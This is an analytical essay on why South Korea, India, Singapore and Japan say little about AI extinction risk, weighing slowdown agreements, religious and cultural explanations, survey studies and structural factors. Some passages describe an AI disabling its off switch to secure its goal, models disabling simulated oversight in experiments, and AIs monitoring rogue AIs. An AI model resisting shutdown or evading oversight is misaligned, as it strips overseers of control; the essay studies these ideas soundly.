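The speakers in Seoul made an argument that any country behind the frontier could use. It has four premises, though they did not spell out the last one:

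1. The leading countries will continue whatever a trailing country does.
2. If the trailing country slows while they continue, it falls further behind.
3. Falling further behind would harm it.
4. Its slowdown would remove little of the danger.

If all four premises are true, a country that slows alone gives something up for almost no benefit. But Amodei had proposed a coordinated slowdown, so it matters whether the premises also count against joining an international agreement.

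Trump's response makes the first premise convincing for the autumn of 2026. But the premise is a prediction about what other governments will do without an agreement, and an agreement is meant to change what they do. South Korea could promise to slow on the condition that the United States and China slow too. If they refused, the promise would never take effect, and Korean developers would have lost nothing. Governments often write treaties that come into force only after enough countries have joined.

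The second premise is almost entirely a matter of arithmetic, but the result depends on who slows down. Suppose one unit is a month of progress at normal speed, and the leader has reached 24 units and the trailing country 12. The table shows where each would be a year later if slowing down meant working at half speed.

| | Leader | Trailing country | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows | 36 | 24 | 12 |
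| Only the trailing country slows | 36 | 18 | 18 |
| Both slow | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Only the leader slows | 30 | 24 | 6 |

In this example, the gap widens by half if the trailing country slows alone and stays the same if both countries slow. An agreement that restricted only the most capable models would slow the leader but not the trailing country, at least until the trailing country reached the limit itself, so a government that wants to catch up has a reason to support one. The example is too favourable in one respect, because trailing developers learn from the leaders' published work and would probably slow down somewhat when the leaders did.

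The design of an agreement matters a great deal to South Korea and India. A common ceiling on capability would allow every country to reach the same level, while freezing each country's computing power at its present level would preserve the American and Chinese lead for as long as the agreement lasted. MK worries about that lead being preserved, and suspicion is reasonable when the leading companies are the ones proposing a slowdown.

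Falling behind would harm some of the four countries more than others. South Korea has made its rank a national goal, and the American export control in June showed that access to foreign models can end suddenly. A wider gap at the frontier would do India less harm if the analysts are right that adoption is the more immediate concern. Singapore's plans depend more on being a trusted place to use and test AI than on building the best model. An agreement could also reduce the harm by guaranteeing access to foreign models, which would address South Korea's fear of being cut off and cost less than building a domestic rival to Mythos.

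The last premise is true as long as a country's own models are well behind, but it is not a reason to reject an agreement. Under one, the trailing country would benefit from American and Chinese restraint while giving up much less than either. South Korea could contribute more than one would expect from its models' abilities, because its companies make much of the advanced memory that AI chips need. Ha wants the country to be irreplaceable in the supply chain, which would give it some influence over the terms of an agreement.

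Cheating is a more serious objection to an agreement than any of these premises. A training run is easier to hide than a missile test. If an American or Chinese company secretly continued at full speed, South Korea would be slowing down alone without knowing it, and the Seoul speakers' argument would apply in full. The risk of cheating is a reason to insist on inspectors inside the companies, as MK does, or on an international body that can verify compliance, as the leaders of Singapore and 19 other countries suggested exploring. Until such a system exists, a trailing country can reasonably refuse to slow down if others only promise to do the same, but it has good reason to help design the inspections.

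## Whether extinction fears come from Western religion

Economic interest may explain why officials do not want to slow AI, but not why so few people in these countries talk about extinction in the first place. One popular explanation is religious. Americans and Europeans grew up among Jewish and Christian stories about the end of the world, it goes, and so they expect AI to end it. In steps, the argument is:

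1. Stories of extinction by AI have the same form as Jewish and Christian accounts of the apocalypse.
2. That form is absent from the religious cultures of Asia.
3. Because it is absent, extinction by AI comes to mind less readily there and gets less attention.

The conclusion is about risk salience, not about how likely extinction is.

### Geraci, Cave and Dihal

Robert Geraci, an American scholar of religion, worked out the first premise in the most detail. His *Apocalyptic AI* (2008) identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief. Believers feel alienated in this world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to live there in purified bodies. He found the same elements in popular science books, above all those of the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

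*The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) explains the parallel. Moravec and Kurzweil see the body as the source of alienation, because people learn slowly, forget quickly and die. They expect machines to become vastly more intelligent than people, who will then copy their minds into machines and live for ever. They also hope to resurrect the dead by simulating them. Almost all such writers reject the God of the Bible, but in their books technological progress is as inevitable as God's plan was for the early Christians. Geraci contrasts this with Japan, where Buddhism and Shinto, in which objects as well as people have spirits, support other stories about robots.

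Geraci (2016) later compared the United States with India in *A tale of two futures* and argued that religions differ strikingly in their views of history. Christian theologians fitted technology into a linear history that ends in a final conflict and a New Jerusalem. American enthusiasts kept this linear view without the Christianity. This suggests a more careful version of the argument's second premise, that Asian religions have end-time stories but set them in a different kind of time.

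Cave and Dihal (2023), in *Imagining AI*, offer a broader version of the argument, in which religion is one influence alongside philosophy, literature and film. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where both editors worked, the book came out of a four-year project on how different cultures perceive AI's risks and benefits, and each of its 25 chapters covers a region or culture. The Singapore chapter, by Cheryl Julia Lee and Graham Matthews, is about "intelligent infrastructure" and humans as resources, themes that seem closer to public administration than to religious ideas of the apocalypse.

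This version is more plausible than a purely religious one, but it makes the second premise harder to defend. Cave and Dihal also write that Hollywood's stories dominate perceptions of AI in the English-speaking West "and beyond". An engineer in Bangalore has probably seen *The Terminator*. In 1924, a Tokyo theatre staged Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.*, the Czech play in which robots kill nearly everybody.

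### Hope of salvation and fear of extinction

Geraci was mainly explaining hopes about AI. Moravec thought that antisocial software would sell poorly and companies would soon stop making it, which is close to the opposite of worrying about loss of control. Geraci and Robinson (2019) do connect AI to extinction in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, noting that some people expect it to end humanity violently while others expect it to make humans like gods. But the detailed religious parallels, such as the new body and the resurrection of the dead, all concern the hopes.

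Moynihan, a historian of ideas and visiting researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, finds a parallel that fits the fear better in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*. Late medieval theologians such as William of Ockham imagined God as an all-powerful agent whom no human idea of goodness could bind, and they distinguished what God does from what God could do. Moynihan thinks this distinction resembles the one researchers now draw between a superintelligence aligned with human interests and one that is not.

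He also thinks that apocalypse and extinction are different ideas. An apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe by finally rewarding the good, while extinction ends that order permanently and leaves nobody to care. The first premise is therefore only partly true. AI extinction stories share some features with the apocalypse, such as a sudden break in history and an overwhelming power, but they leave out the reward that made the apocalypse something to hope for.

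### From Turing to the off switch

The fear also has a secular history. In 1951 Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, argued that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine better than people at all such work could design a still better machine, which could do the same again. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

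In 2008 the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a general reason why an AI might not be docile. A system can achieve almost any goal more reliably if it keeps running. Suppose an AI's only goal is to finish a company's accounts by Friday, and it will succeed unless somebody switches it off first, which has a 20% chance of happening. Disabling the switch would raise its chance of success from 80% to 100%. An AI that picks the action most likely to succeed will therefore disable the switch, without any malice or fear of death, and it would do the same if its goal were to prove a theorem or order stationery.

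The claim doesn't apply to a system that cannot plan, or to one that gives enough weight to obeying people, and sceptics doubt that developers will build anything that single-minded. This dispute is about engineering rather than religion, and the laboratory experiments in which models disabled simulated oversight are relevant to it.

A defender of the religious argument could reply that although the reasoning is secular, Westerners find it gripping because they already know the story from religion. That may be so, but it turns the first premise into a claim about how people receive the reasoning, and the only way to check that claim is to compare people from different religious backgrounds.

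### Asian accounts of the end

The second premise is false as first stated. Hindu texts divide time into four ages that get steadily worse, and the present one, the Kali Yuga, is the last. At its end Kalki, the tenth incarnation of the god Vishnu, arrives on a white horse with a sword, destroys the wicked and begins a new golden age. In Revelation, Christ also rides a white horse to the final battle.

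By the usual reckoning, the Kali Yuga began in 3102 BC and lasts 432,000 years, so it will end in about 427,000 years. But the Brahma Kumaris, a religious movement that began in British India in the 1930s, teach that the whole cycle of ages takes only 5,000 years and that its destructive end is near.

Medieval Japanese Buddhists believed in an age of decline (*mappō*), when people can no longer properly follow the Buddha's teaching. Many calculated that it had begun in 1052, and the wars and disasters that followed seemed to confirm this. The danger in this tradition is mostly to people's salvation rather than their survival. Belief in Maitreya, the Buddha who will restore the teaching, has led to more violence. Scripture puts his arrival in the remote future, but rebels in China repeatedly announced that he was about to arrive, and Gung Ye, who founded a Korean kingdom in 901, declared that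 he was Maitreya.

The best-known modern case is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released sarin nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 and killed more than a dozen people. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, predicted an Armageddon that his followers would survive. He drew on Buddhism and Hinduism but also on Revelation and Nostradamus, so defenders of the argument can say he imported the idea of an apocalypse from the West. If he did, the idea was available in Japan by the 1990s, and educated people there, including trained scientists, found it convincing.

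Japanese novelists and artists had been imagining the destruction of Japan, and sometimes of all humanity, for decades. In a 1964 novel by Sakyo Komatsu, an escaped biological weapon kills almost everybody outside Antarctica. Osamu Tezuka, who created the friendly robot Astro Boy, also wrote a story very close to the fears of AI causing extinction that Japanese culture supposedly lacks. In *Future*, a part of his manga *Phoenix* that first appeared in 1967, computers govern humanity's last cities, and a disagreement between two of them leads to a nuclear war that wipes out the human race. Hiroshima and earthquakes probably influenced these stories more than scripture did.

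### Cyclical and final endings

Defenders of the view that extinction fears come from Western religion can still distinguish endings that repeat from endings that happen once. A golden age follows the Kali Yuga, and Maitreya teaches what people had forgotten. Even in *Future*, one immortal survivor lives to see life evolve again. Someone who believes the world has ended and restarted many times might find extinction less alarming than someone who believes history happens only once.

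| | Cause | When | Afterwards | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian apocalypse | God | Soon, for many believers | A perfect world for the saved | No |
| End of the Kali Yuga | Kalki, after moral decline | In about 427,000 years | A new golden age | Yes |
| Buddhist age of decline | People lose the teaching | Since 1052, by a Japanese reckoning | Maitreya restores the teaching | Yes |
| Moravec's and Kurzweil's future | Technological progress | Within decades | Copied minds live for ever | No |
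| Extinction by AI | AI that people cannot control | Unknown; some say soon | No people | No |

The distinction helps the argument to some extent, because extinction by AI, like the Christian apocalypse, would happen once and perhaps soon. But something good follows every other ending in the table, so in that respect the Christian story is closer to the Hindu one than to extinction by AI. Extinction by AI is also the only ending in the table that people hope to prevent. The signatories of the 2023 extinction statement wanted governments to reduce the risk, which would be pointless if extinction were part of a divine plan.

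Geraci's own work in India counts against the view that cyclical time keeps these ideas out. *A tale of two futures* concludes that technology's promises of salvation can draw equally on Christian and Hindu views of time. Lokmat Times' *Rethinking India's global approach to AI* (2022), a summary of his later book, reports that Indian scientists and futurists have adopted the American vision and revised it in light of Hindu values. The Comparison Project's *Saffron Singularity*, an announcement of one of his lectures, adds that stories about AI have in turn prompted new ways of thinking about India's traditional myths and gods.

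Geraci based this partly on fieldwork in Bengaluru. The scientists he met there usually told him first that religion and science had little to do with each other in India, and then described religious rituals in their laboratories. In an AI and Faith interview, *Professor Robert Geraci Discusses Epic and Alternative Life in AI*, he conceded that a scholar of religion may be inclined to see religion wherever he goes. The first premise calls for the same caution, because anyone looking for loose resemblances to the apocalypse will find many.

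### Christians in South Korea and Singapore

If Christian stories make people worry about AI, Asian Christians should worry more than their non-Christian neighbours. Christians made up 27.6% of South Korea's population in the 2015 census (19.7% Protestant and 7.9% Catholic) and 18.9% of Singapore residents aged 15 and over in the 2020 census. The share was only 2.3% in India's 2011 census, and estimates for Japan are about 1%. India and Singapore also have large Muslim minorities (14.2% and 15.6% in the same censuses), and Islam has its own account of the last days.

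Korean Protestants are familiar with the idea of an apocalypse. In 1992, thousands of followers of the Seoul preacher Lee Jang-rim expected Christ to take them up to heaven on 28 October. A court later jailed Lee for fraud after hearing that he had bought bonds maturing in 1993, after the predicted date.

If this argument is right, South Koreans should be much more anxious about AI than the Japanese. They were less anxious in Pew's 2025 survey, though it did not ask about extinction. The 2023 extinction statement gives the argument some support, since South Korea had nearly twice as many signatories per head as Japan, but both numbers were tiny. National figures are a poor test anyway, because they do not show whether the worried Koreans are the Christian ones.

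### Studies of religion and attitudes to AI

Several surveys have compared individuals, mostly in the United States, with conflicting results. *God or the Machine?* (2026) links stronger religious commitment to negative attitudes to AI, measured as anxiety in a representative sample of 1,021 Chileans and as a sense of threat among 411 religious Americans. The researchers examined three possible reasons in the American sample, none of which concerns the end of the world: less progressive moral views, the belief that God created humans in his own image, and an aversion to "playing God".

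The Barna Group, an American polling firm that studies religion, found that practising Christians were as likely as Americans generally to call AI a threat (57%) and more likely to think it was making the world better (62%, against 53% of all adults). Fel and Kozak (2025) likewise found that Christians had moderate and slightly positive feelings about AI, while non-believers had the most intense ones. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng and Law, 2026), a study of 695 Americans, found that religious people were receptive to moral guidance from AI, contrary to the common assumption that they would resist it.

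Only one of the studies measured beliefs about the end of the world. *End of world beliefs are common* (Billet, White and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,409 American adults, about a third of whom expected the world to end in their lifetime. The psychologists asked how soon the end would come, whether humans or God would cause it, how much control people had over it, and whether it would be good or bad. They then randomly assigned each person one of five kinds of global risk to judge.

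People who thought that the end was near, or that humans would cause it, saw the risks as more severe, which supports a link between apocalyptic belief and concern. But those who expected God to end the world were less willing to support extreme measures to prevent a disaster. Evangelical Protestants and Muslims held that belief most strongly, according to *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026). So the people who take the biblical apocalypse most literally may be harder to recruit for AI safety.

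The study provides little evidence about AI in particular. DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) notes that the study's technological category covered both AI and disinformation. Only about 280 people would have answered about that category, or fewer than 50 from each of the six religious groups if the groups were the same size. The sample included no separate group of Hindus or Buddhists, and the researchers left societies with a cyclical view of time to future work.

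Even a clear correlation between religion and worry about AI would be hard to interpret, because automation may affect both. *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* presents evidence that automation makes people less religious, and reports that the share of people with no religion rose by more than 10% in both Singapore and South Korea within ten years. If working with advanced machines makes people both less religious and more relaxed about AI, believers will look more worried even if stories about the apocalypse have not influenced them.

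Researchers could test the third premise directly by asking Christians, Buddhists and non-believers of similar age and education in Seoul or Singapore how likely they think it is that people will lose control of AI. None of these studies did that, so the premise remains a guess.

### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

Even if the argument were right and Westerners feared AI only because of Revelation, AI could still be dangerous. When Georges Lemaître, a Belgian physicist and Catholic priest, proposed around 1930 that the universe had a beginning, some physicists distrusted the idea because it sounded like Genesis. Astronomers settled the question by detecting the radiation that a hot, dense early universe would have left behind.

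Critics often use the resemblance to religion against people who warn about AI. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for Just Tech, sets the AI scenario beside a list of dates for which people predicted the apocalypse. The list is a good reason to distrust prophecy as a method, but it is weaker evidence about extinction, because nobody would be alive to read it if one of the predictions had come true.

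*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* makes a more careful criticism of the philosopher Toby Ord, who in 2020 put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 1,000 from climate change. The essay suggests that implicit religious narratives led Ord to overemphasise AI. That is possible, but it would not tell us what the correct estimate is. If religion had inflated Ord's figure for AI tenfold, the corrected figure would be 1 in 100, still ten times his figure for climate change.

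The same reasoning applies to people who are calm about AI. If a Japanese official worries little about extinction because of a Buddhist upbringing, the official may still be right. Anyone who wants to show that the official is wrong has to find a mistake in the official's reasons.

A belief's origins matter when nothing else supports it. Someone who puts the risk at 10% only because it feels right should ask where that feeling came from, and so should someone who just feels sure that nothing will go wrong. Moynihan recommends this vigilance but insists that the risks are real. One check is whether people from other traditions accept the same reasoning. Some do, including the Chinese scientists who helped convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and Yamakawa and his colleagues in Japan. Although they may have first met the idea in Western writing, they were free to reject it.

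## Whether Asian cultures are friendlier to robots and AI

Another popular explanation based on religion is that Asian religions shape how people see machines. According to this argument, Shinto and Buddhism hold that objects can have a spirit, and popular stories present robots as friends, so Japanese people treat machines as partners and worry less about them. Most of the evidence concerns Japan and robots. To explain what the four governments write about severe AI risks, the argument would also have to hold for South Korea, Singapore and India, and for AI far more capable than a household robot.

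### Ito's essay and techno-animism

Joi Ito, a Japanese investor who then directed the MIT Media Lab, makes the case in the lab's *Why Westerners fear robots and the Japanese do not*. He writes that Shinto does not treat humans as special and finds spirits in everything, including rocks, tools and homes. He remembers a Japanese professor showing a picture of a factory robot, with a cap and a name, that workers treated as a colleague. He also wonders whether Westerners fear robots because slave-owning societies feared revolt.

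Anthropologists call the habit of attributing life or spirit to machines techno-animism. In *Does Japan really have robot mania*, MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2008) explain its appeal by reasoning that if a stone or tree can have a spirit, so can a robot. They contrast this with Judaism, Christianity and Islam, in which building a humanlike machine may look like idolatry or taking over God's role.

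Spirits are not always friendly, however. In a medieval Japanese tale, discarded tools come to life and take revenge on their owners. Korea does not fit the idea about slavery well. It had a large class of hereditary slaves until the nineteenth century, yet few South Koreans told Pew that they were mainly concerned about AI.

It is also unclear how many Japanese people believe in the spirits. MacDorman and colleagues report that Japanese robotics researchers often cited Shinto animism to explain the country's acceptance of robots, but none admitted to believing in it. Gray (2026) interviewed an older man in Tokyo for *Living with Robots, Life with Robots*. He said he could not live without his companion robot and felt that it had a heart, but added that a computer had created that heart.

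People without a Shinto background can become just as attached to robots. *Bridging East-West Differences in Ethics Guidance for AI and Robotics* (Jecker and Nakazawa, 2022) describes funerals at a Japanese Buddhist temple for Aibo, Sony's robot dog. It also describes American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan who reportedly gave medals to bomb-disposal robots and held funerals for them.

### Government and industry as promoters

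The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson argues that Japan is not inherently "robot-loving" and that the government and companies helped create this image. One of her examples is Innovation 25, a 2007 government plan that came with a story about an imaginary family and its household robot. Sabanovic (2014) similarly argues that the idea that robots belong to Japanese culture comes from continuing efforts by the government and others. Researchers also had a motive to promote this idea, because a story about Japanese uniqueness made their work seem natural and important.

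Osamu Tezuka, who created Astro Boy, made statements that support both sides. Ito quotes him as saying that Japanese people accept robots easily because they do not separate humans from the world around them. But Jecker and Nakazawa quote him giving another explanation, that Japan had lost the war because of science and had developed an inferiority complex about it. Astro Boy, a heroic robot with an atomic engine, was first published in 1951 and fits that history well.

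Employment practices may also have affected attitudes toward robots. MacDorman and colleagues note that Japanese companies tended to retrain workers whose jobs they automated, while American companies more often dismissed them. Workers of any religion have good reason to like robots if they stay employed after automation.

Advertisers often build on attitudes that people already have, so the friendliness may be real even if it has been promoted. Gray accepts much of the criticism but points out that roboticists and owners act on these ideas. Some Japanese shops and cafés, for example, display a blue sticker to show that customers may bring their robots. The historical objection is strongest against the claim that an ancient religion makes this attitude permanent. Surveys and experiments are needed to test whether Japanese people are in fact friendlier to robots.

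### Surveys and reaction-time tests

*A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots* (Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues, 2005) surveyed Dutch, Chinese and Japanese people. The researchers expected the Japanese to be particularly positive about robots but found that they were not.

Two years later, *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo* (Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues, 2007) reported on 467 people of seven nationalities. Each person rated 14 statements on a five-point scale, with higher scores meaning more negative attitudes. On interacting with robots, Americans averaged 1.49, the British 1.67, the Japanese 1.75, Germans 2.10 and the Chinese 2.17. The gap between Japanese and Americans was about 0.4 standard deviations, which means a randomly chosen Japanese person would be more negative than a randomly chosen American about 61% of the time, compared with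 50% if there were no gap. This difference could have been due to chance. The Japanese were significantly less negative than the Germans and the Chinese, so the results do not fit a division between East and West.

The sample was unusual because about half the participants, and 60% of the Japanese participants, came from online forums for Aibo fans. The published figures also conflict. The overall Japanese average (1.75) is lower than the averages for both Japanese Aibo fans (3.23) and other Japanese participants (2.07), which is impossible if all three are correct.

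People answering questionnaires may give the answer they think their culture expects, and MacDorman and colleagues tried to avoid this problem. They tested 479 academics at Indiana University and 237 at Osaka University. In one task, participants used two keys to sort silhouettes of robots and humans, along with pleasant and unpleasant words. Someone who associates robots with unpleasant things will respond faster when robots and unpleasant words share a key.

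In the questionnaire, both groups preferred people to robots, though the preference was about half a point weaker among Japanese men on a seven-point scale. The sorting task showed no such difference, and both groups associated humans more strongly than robots with pleasant words. In a second task, both groups associated robots with weapons, the Americans slightly more strongly. Professors are hardly typical of either country, and 95% of the Japanese professors were men.

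Later studies are just as mixed. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* reports experiments with 669 Japanese and Dutch people. The Japanese gave more positive answers about robots, but a reaction-time test again showed no evidence of a difference. The review *Human–Robot Intimacy* cites research in which Japanese people felt less safe around robots than French people did. *A comparative psychological evaluation of a robotic avatar in Dubai and Japan* cites a study in which Americans became less comfortable as robots became more humanlike, while Japanese people did not.

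In *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space* (2026), Zeng, Fechner and colleagues showed 176 Germans and 169 Japanese people a picture of a street-cleaning robot and asked whether they would accept such robots in their city. Acceptance averaged 5.74 out of 7 among the Germans and 5.44 among the Japanese. Both groups were clearly willing, but the Japanese reported feeling more afraid and more threatened.

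### Cooperation with machines in Japan and the United States

The best evidence that Japan differs comes from behaviour. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, recruited 600 people in Japan and compared them with 604 Americans from an earlier experiment. In one of their two games, the first player can end the game with 30 points for each side or let the second player decide. The second player can give each side 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. Participants received money for their points and knew whether they were playing with a human or an AI.

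When an AI moved first and left the decision to them, 56% of Japanese second players shared the points, compared with 34% of Americans. When the first player was human, 66% of Japanese and 75% of Americans shared. Japanese players who exploited the AI also felt guiltier about it than Americans who did, averaging 2.5 against 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6.

This shows consideration for machines more than trust in them. The first player is the one who has to trust, and Japanese and American first players left the decision to the AI at almost the same rate (79% and 78%). Japanese second players were less likely than American ones to expect the AI to cooperate (70% against 83%).

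The experiment by Karpus and colleagues had only a 23% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one it observed between how Japanese participants treated AIs and humans, so it does not show that Japanese people treat the two alike. It also does not show that animism explains how the participants treated AIs. Karpus and colleagues suggest that Japanese participants may have cared more about their reputation, or imagined a person who would benefit from the machine's points.

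### Which findings replicate

The table compares Japan with one other country in each row. The gaps in standard deviations (SD) are calculated from the published results.

| Study | Compared with | Measure | Friendlier group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartneck and colleagues, 2007 | United States | Attitude to interacting with robots | United States, possibly by chance | 0.4 SD |
| Bartneck and colleagues, 2007 | Germany | Attitude to interacting with robots | Japan | 0.5 SD |
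| MacDorman and colleagues | United States | Stated preference between robots and people (men) | Japan | 0.4 SD |
| MacDorman and colleagues | United States | Reaction times with pleasant words | Neither | About 0 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Germany | Accepting a cleaning robot | Germany | 0.2 SD |
| Karpus and colleagues | United States | Sharing points with an AI | Japan | 22 percentage points |

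The most consistent finding is that Japanese people are not exceptionally enthusiastic about robots. Two studies also found that they express somewhat warmer attitudes in questionnaires but show no greater liking in reaction-time tests. The comparison with Germany reversed between 2007 and 2026, perhaps because the studies asked about different robots and recruited different people. The finding on considerate treatment of AI needs to be replicated, since the difference between the countries in Karpus and colleagues' second game could have been due to chance.

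### South Korea, Singapore and India

Researchers have studied the other three countries much less, and the results for South Korea conflict. *Designing for culturally responsive social robots* summarises several studies. In one, Korean students were more negative than others about the social influence of robots. In another, Korean parents objected less to robot tutors than Japanese or Spanish parents did. In a third, Korean and Chinese participants found a sociable robot more likeable and trustworthy than Germans did.

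The evidence on Singapore is narrower still. In *Cultural differences in joint attention and engagement in mutual gaze*, Singaporeans were more likely than Italians to follow the gaze of a robot face on a screen. This suggests they reacted to the face as a social signal, but it doesn't necessarily mean they trusted the robot, since people also follow the gaze of strangers they don't trust.

India appears in one of the few large experiments that used AI instead of robots. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 1,100 people in ten countries talk to a chatbot for about four minutes and rate how humanlike it was from 1 to 5. The countries fell into two groups, with an average rating of 3.98 across India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across Japan, South Korea, the United States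 and Germany.

If Shinto made people see machines as more human, Japan should not be in the same group as the United States and Germany. Hinduism is not an obvious explanation for India's rating either, because India's group includes mostly Muslim Egypt and mostly Christian Brazil. Most countries had only 100 participants, and the researchers noticed the grouping after collecting the data. In a second experiment, with 2,400 people in six countries, making the chatbot more humanlike did not raise trust in every country.

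### From household robots to highly capable AI

Someone who loves a robot dog may not want an AI to run the power grid. None of these studies measured both how much people liked robots and whether the same people thought humans could control a highly capable AI, so they don't show whether the two attitudes are related.

This friendliness may not carry over to more capable AI. Both groups of academics rated people as more threatening than robots, and MacDorman and colleagues think this was probably because people can control robots but not other people. If so, the participants were comfortable with robots because they took control for granted, and control is in doubt with more capable AI. In the experiment on sharing points, Japanese people were kinder than Americans to an AI that was at their mercy, but behaved just like Americans when they were at the AI's mercy.

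Jecker and Nakazawa connect robot culture with AI policy. They discuss a review of 84 AI ethics documents from around the world, most of which endorsed transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. They consider these values precautionary and Western, and want international guidance to include more of Japan's optimism. But Japan's own guidelines for business endorse much the same values, so if Japan has a robot-friendly culture, it has not kept precaution out of the country's official documents.

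### Yamakawa's proposal for partnership

Hiroshi Yamakawa, the Tokyo researcher who earlier proposed the study of Post-Singularity Symbiosis, wants to base AI safety on partnership with machines. He released *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* on 13 June 2025. Its single sentence calls symbiosis between humans and AIs humanity's "most promising route to a sustainable future", and the accompanying text appeals to Japan's tradition of welcoming robots as companions. More than 170 people had signed it by July. One early signatory was Roman Yampolskiy, an American researcher known for arguing that people cannot control superintelligence.

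In an NDTV column that month, *Make the Robot Your Colleague, Not Overlord*, Catherine Thorbecke saw "some truth" in the cultural argument. She cited a 2024 Ipsos survey in which 25% of people in Japan said that products using AI made them nervous, compared with 64% of Americans. But people in Japan also expect little from AI, which may explain the low figure better than affection for it.

Yamakawa himself is far from relaxed. According to Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, he considers superintelligence unavoidable and warns that it might push humanity aside to protect itself. He proposes four measures:

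- helping AIs to develop ethics of their own that favour humans;
- an "immune system" of AIs that monitor and restrain rogue ones;
- an international framework for joint defence by humans and AIs;
- human organisations that AIs trust, which would manage a gradual transition to government led by AI.

He appeals to Japan as the home of Astro Boy, yet he expects control to fail, which counts against the idea that people who like robots will not worry about loss of control. The proposal also conflicts with official policy, since under Japan's Social Principles people should use AI as a tool. According to the report on the dialogue, employees of AI companies find it hard to sign for a similar reason.

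One online commenter on the manifesto objected that equal coexistence with a superintelligence would first require solving alignment or control. Another replied that the manifesto implies more work on both and is also meant for a future in which control fails.

In the points game, friendliness toward AI is not enough. If humanity moves first and leaves the decision to an AI that maximizes only its own points, the AI will take everything, because that earns it 100 points and sharing earns it 70, however kindly humanity has treated it. Yamakawa's first measure would change the AI's goals. In *Proposing a Vision for the "Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement"* (2025), he hypothesizes that advanced AI may converge on benevolent values under certain conditions.

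His immune system would change the payoffs instead. If other AIs caught a cheat more than 30% of the time and left it with nothing, cheating would earn fewer than 70 points on average, and even a selfish AI would share. This could work without affection on either side. But the monitoring AIs would have to be reliable and act before a rogue AI did something irreversible.

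## Cultural and structural explanations compared

Yamakawa has also tried to explain why Japan takes so little part in debates about existential risk. His reasons go well beyond friendly robots and are both cultural and structural. Cultural explanations are based on lasting beliefs and habits, such as a religious upbringing or a reluctance to contradict superiors. Structural explanations are based on money, institutions, language and a country's place in the AI industry.

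One way to tell cultural and structural explanations apart is to imagine a Japanese official who moves from the economy ministry in Tokyo to Britain's AI Security Institute. If the official soon starts writing about loss of control, the old job explains the earlier silence on it better than upbringing does, whereas upbringing is the better explanation if the official keeps writing about trust and coexistence. The two kinds of explanation can also overlap, because a government that promotes stories about household robots for decades may create a cultural habit that outlasts the policy.

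### Yamakawa's reasons for Japanese passivity

Yamakawa gave eight reasons and grouped them under cultural, psychological and international factors. The table regroups them by whether each would still apply to the official in the new job.

| Yamakawa's reason | Yamakawa's group | Family | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polytheism and friendly anime robots make AI seem like a partner | Cultural | Cultural | People keep their upbringing when they change jobs |
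| *Sontaku*, guessing what superiors want and avoiding dissent, stops people from raising risks | Cultural | Both | It is a habit, but it matters most where superiors control careers |
| People prefer concrete situations to abstract argument | Cultural | Cultural | It is a habit of thought, if it is really stronger in Japan |
| "Agile governance", which favours flexible responses, delays work on long-term risks | Cultural | Structural | Officials chose this policy and can replace it |
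| People do not realise how feasible AGI is | Psychological | Structural | Teaching and better information can change it |
| The risk is too large to seem real | Psychological | Neither | People everywhere may react this way |
| The debate is mostly in English | International | Structural | Translation can reduce the problem |
| Other countries expect little from Japan | International | Structural | It follows from Japan's small part in frontier AI |

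Only two of Yamakawa's four cultural reasons are clearly cultural by this test. The preference for concrete situations is the more interesting one, because it concerns how people argue. An official with this preference might ignore the claim that AI has a small chance of killing everyone, yet act at once on a report that agents have broken into a company's servers. But many British and American officials would probably do the same.

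Esa Koskinen, a volunteer director of the group AI Safety Tokyo, writes in *Case for funding AI safety in Japan* (2026) that Japanese culture tends to value safety and caution while also being optimistic about technology. This is one well-informed participant's judgement, not backed by measurements. Cultural explanations can also fit opposite outcomes. If Japan had led the world in warning about extinction from AI, commentators could have credited the same caution.

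### Developers, computing power and jobs

Employees of frontier developers see new AI abilities before anyone else, and some of them warn the public. About 60 people at Google DeepMind signed the 2023 extinction statement, more than three times the number of signatories in all four countries combined. A country with few frontier developers will have few insiders to give such warnings, whatever its culture.

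Computing power affects which problems people choose. Ajay, a research engineer at a Tokyo company building a test environment for Japan's AI safety institute, discusses this in *AI safety in Japan has deeper problems than capital* (2026). Ajay reports that people who deal with Asian policymakers largely agree that computing gives those governments no bargaining power. Many Southeast Asian countries have therefore concentrated on checking and accrediting AI systems that companies already use. This would produce a responsible-AI framing even among people who were very worried about catastrophe, because they can test a deployed product without thousands of chips.

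Pay is another obstacle. Ajay argues that no Asian middle power can match American or Chinese salaries for AI researchers, so talented people leave. Those who stay may not find a safety job. Koskinen describes a Japanese field that organised about 80 events in a year but depends mostly on volunteers. People close to Koskinen made 20 to 25 grant applications in 2026, and only tiny ones for venue fees succeeded. About a dozen of Koskinen's contacts had come to Japan, done independent research for around six months and left the field when they could not get funding.

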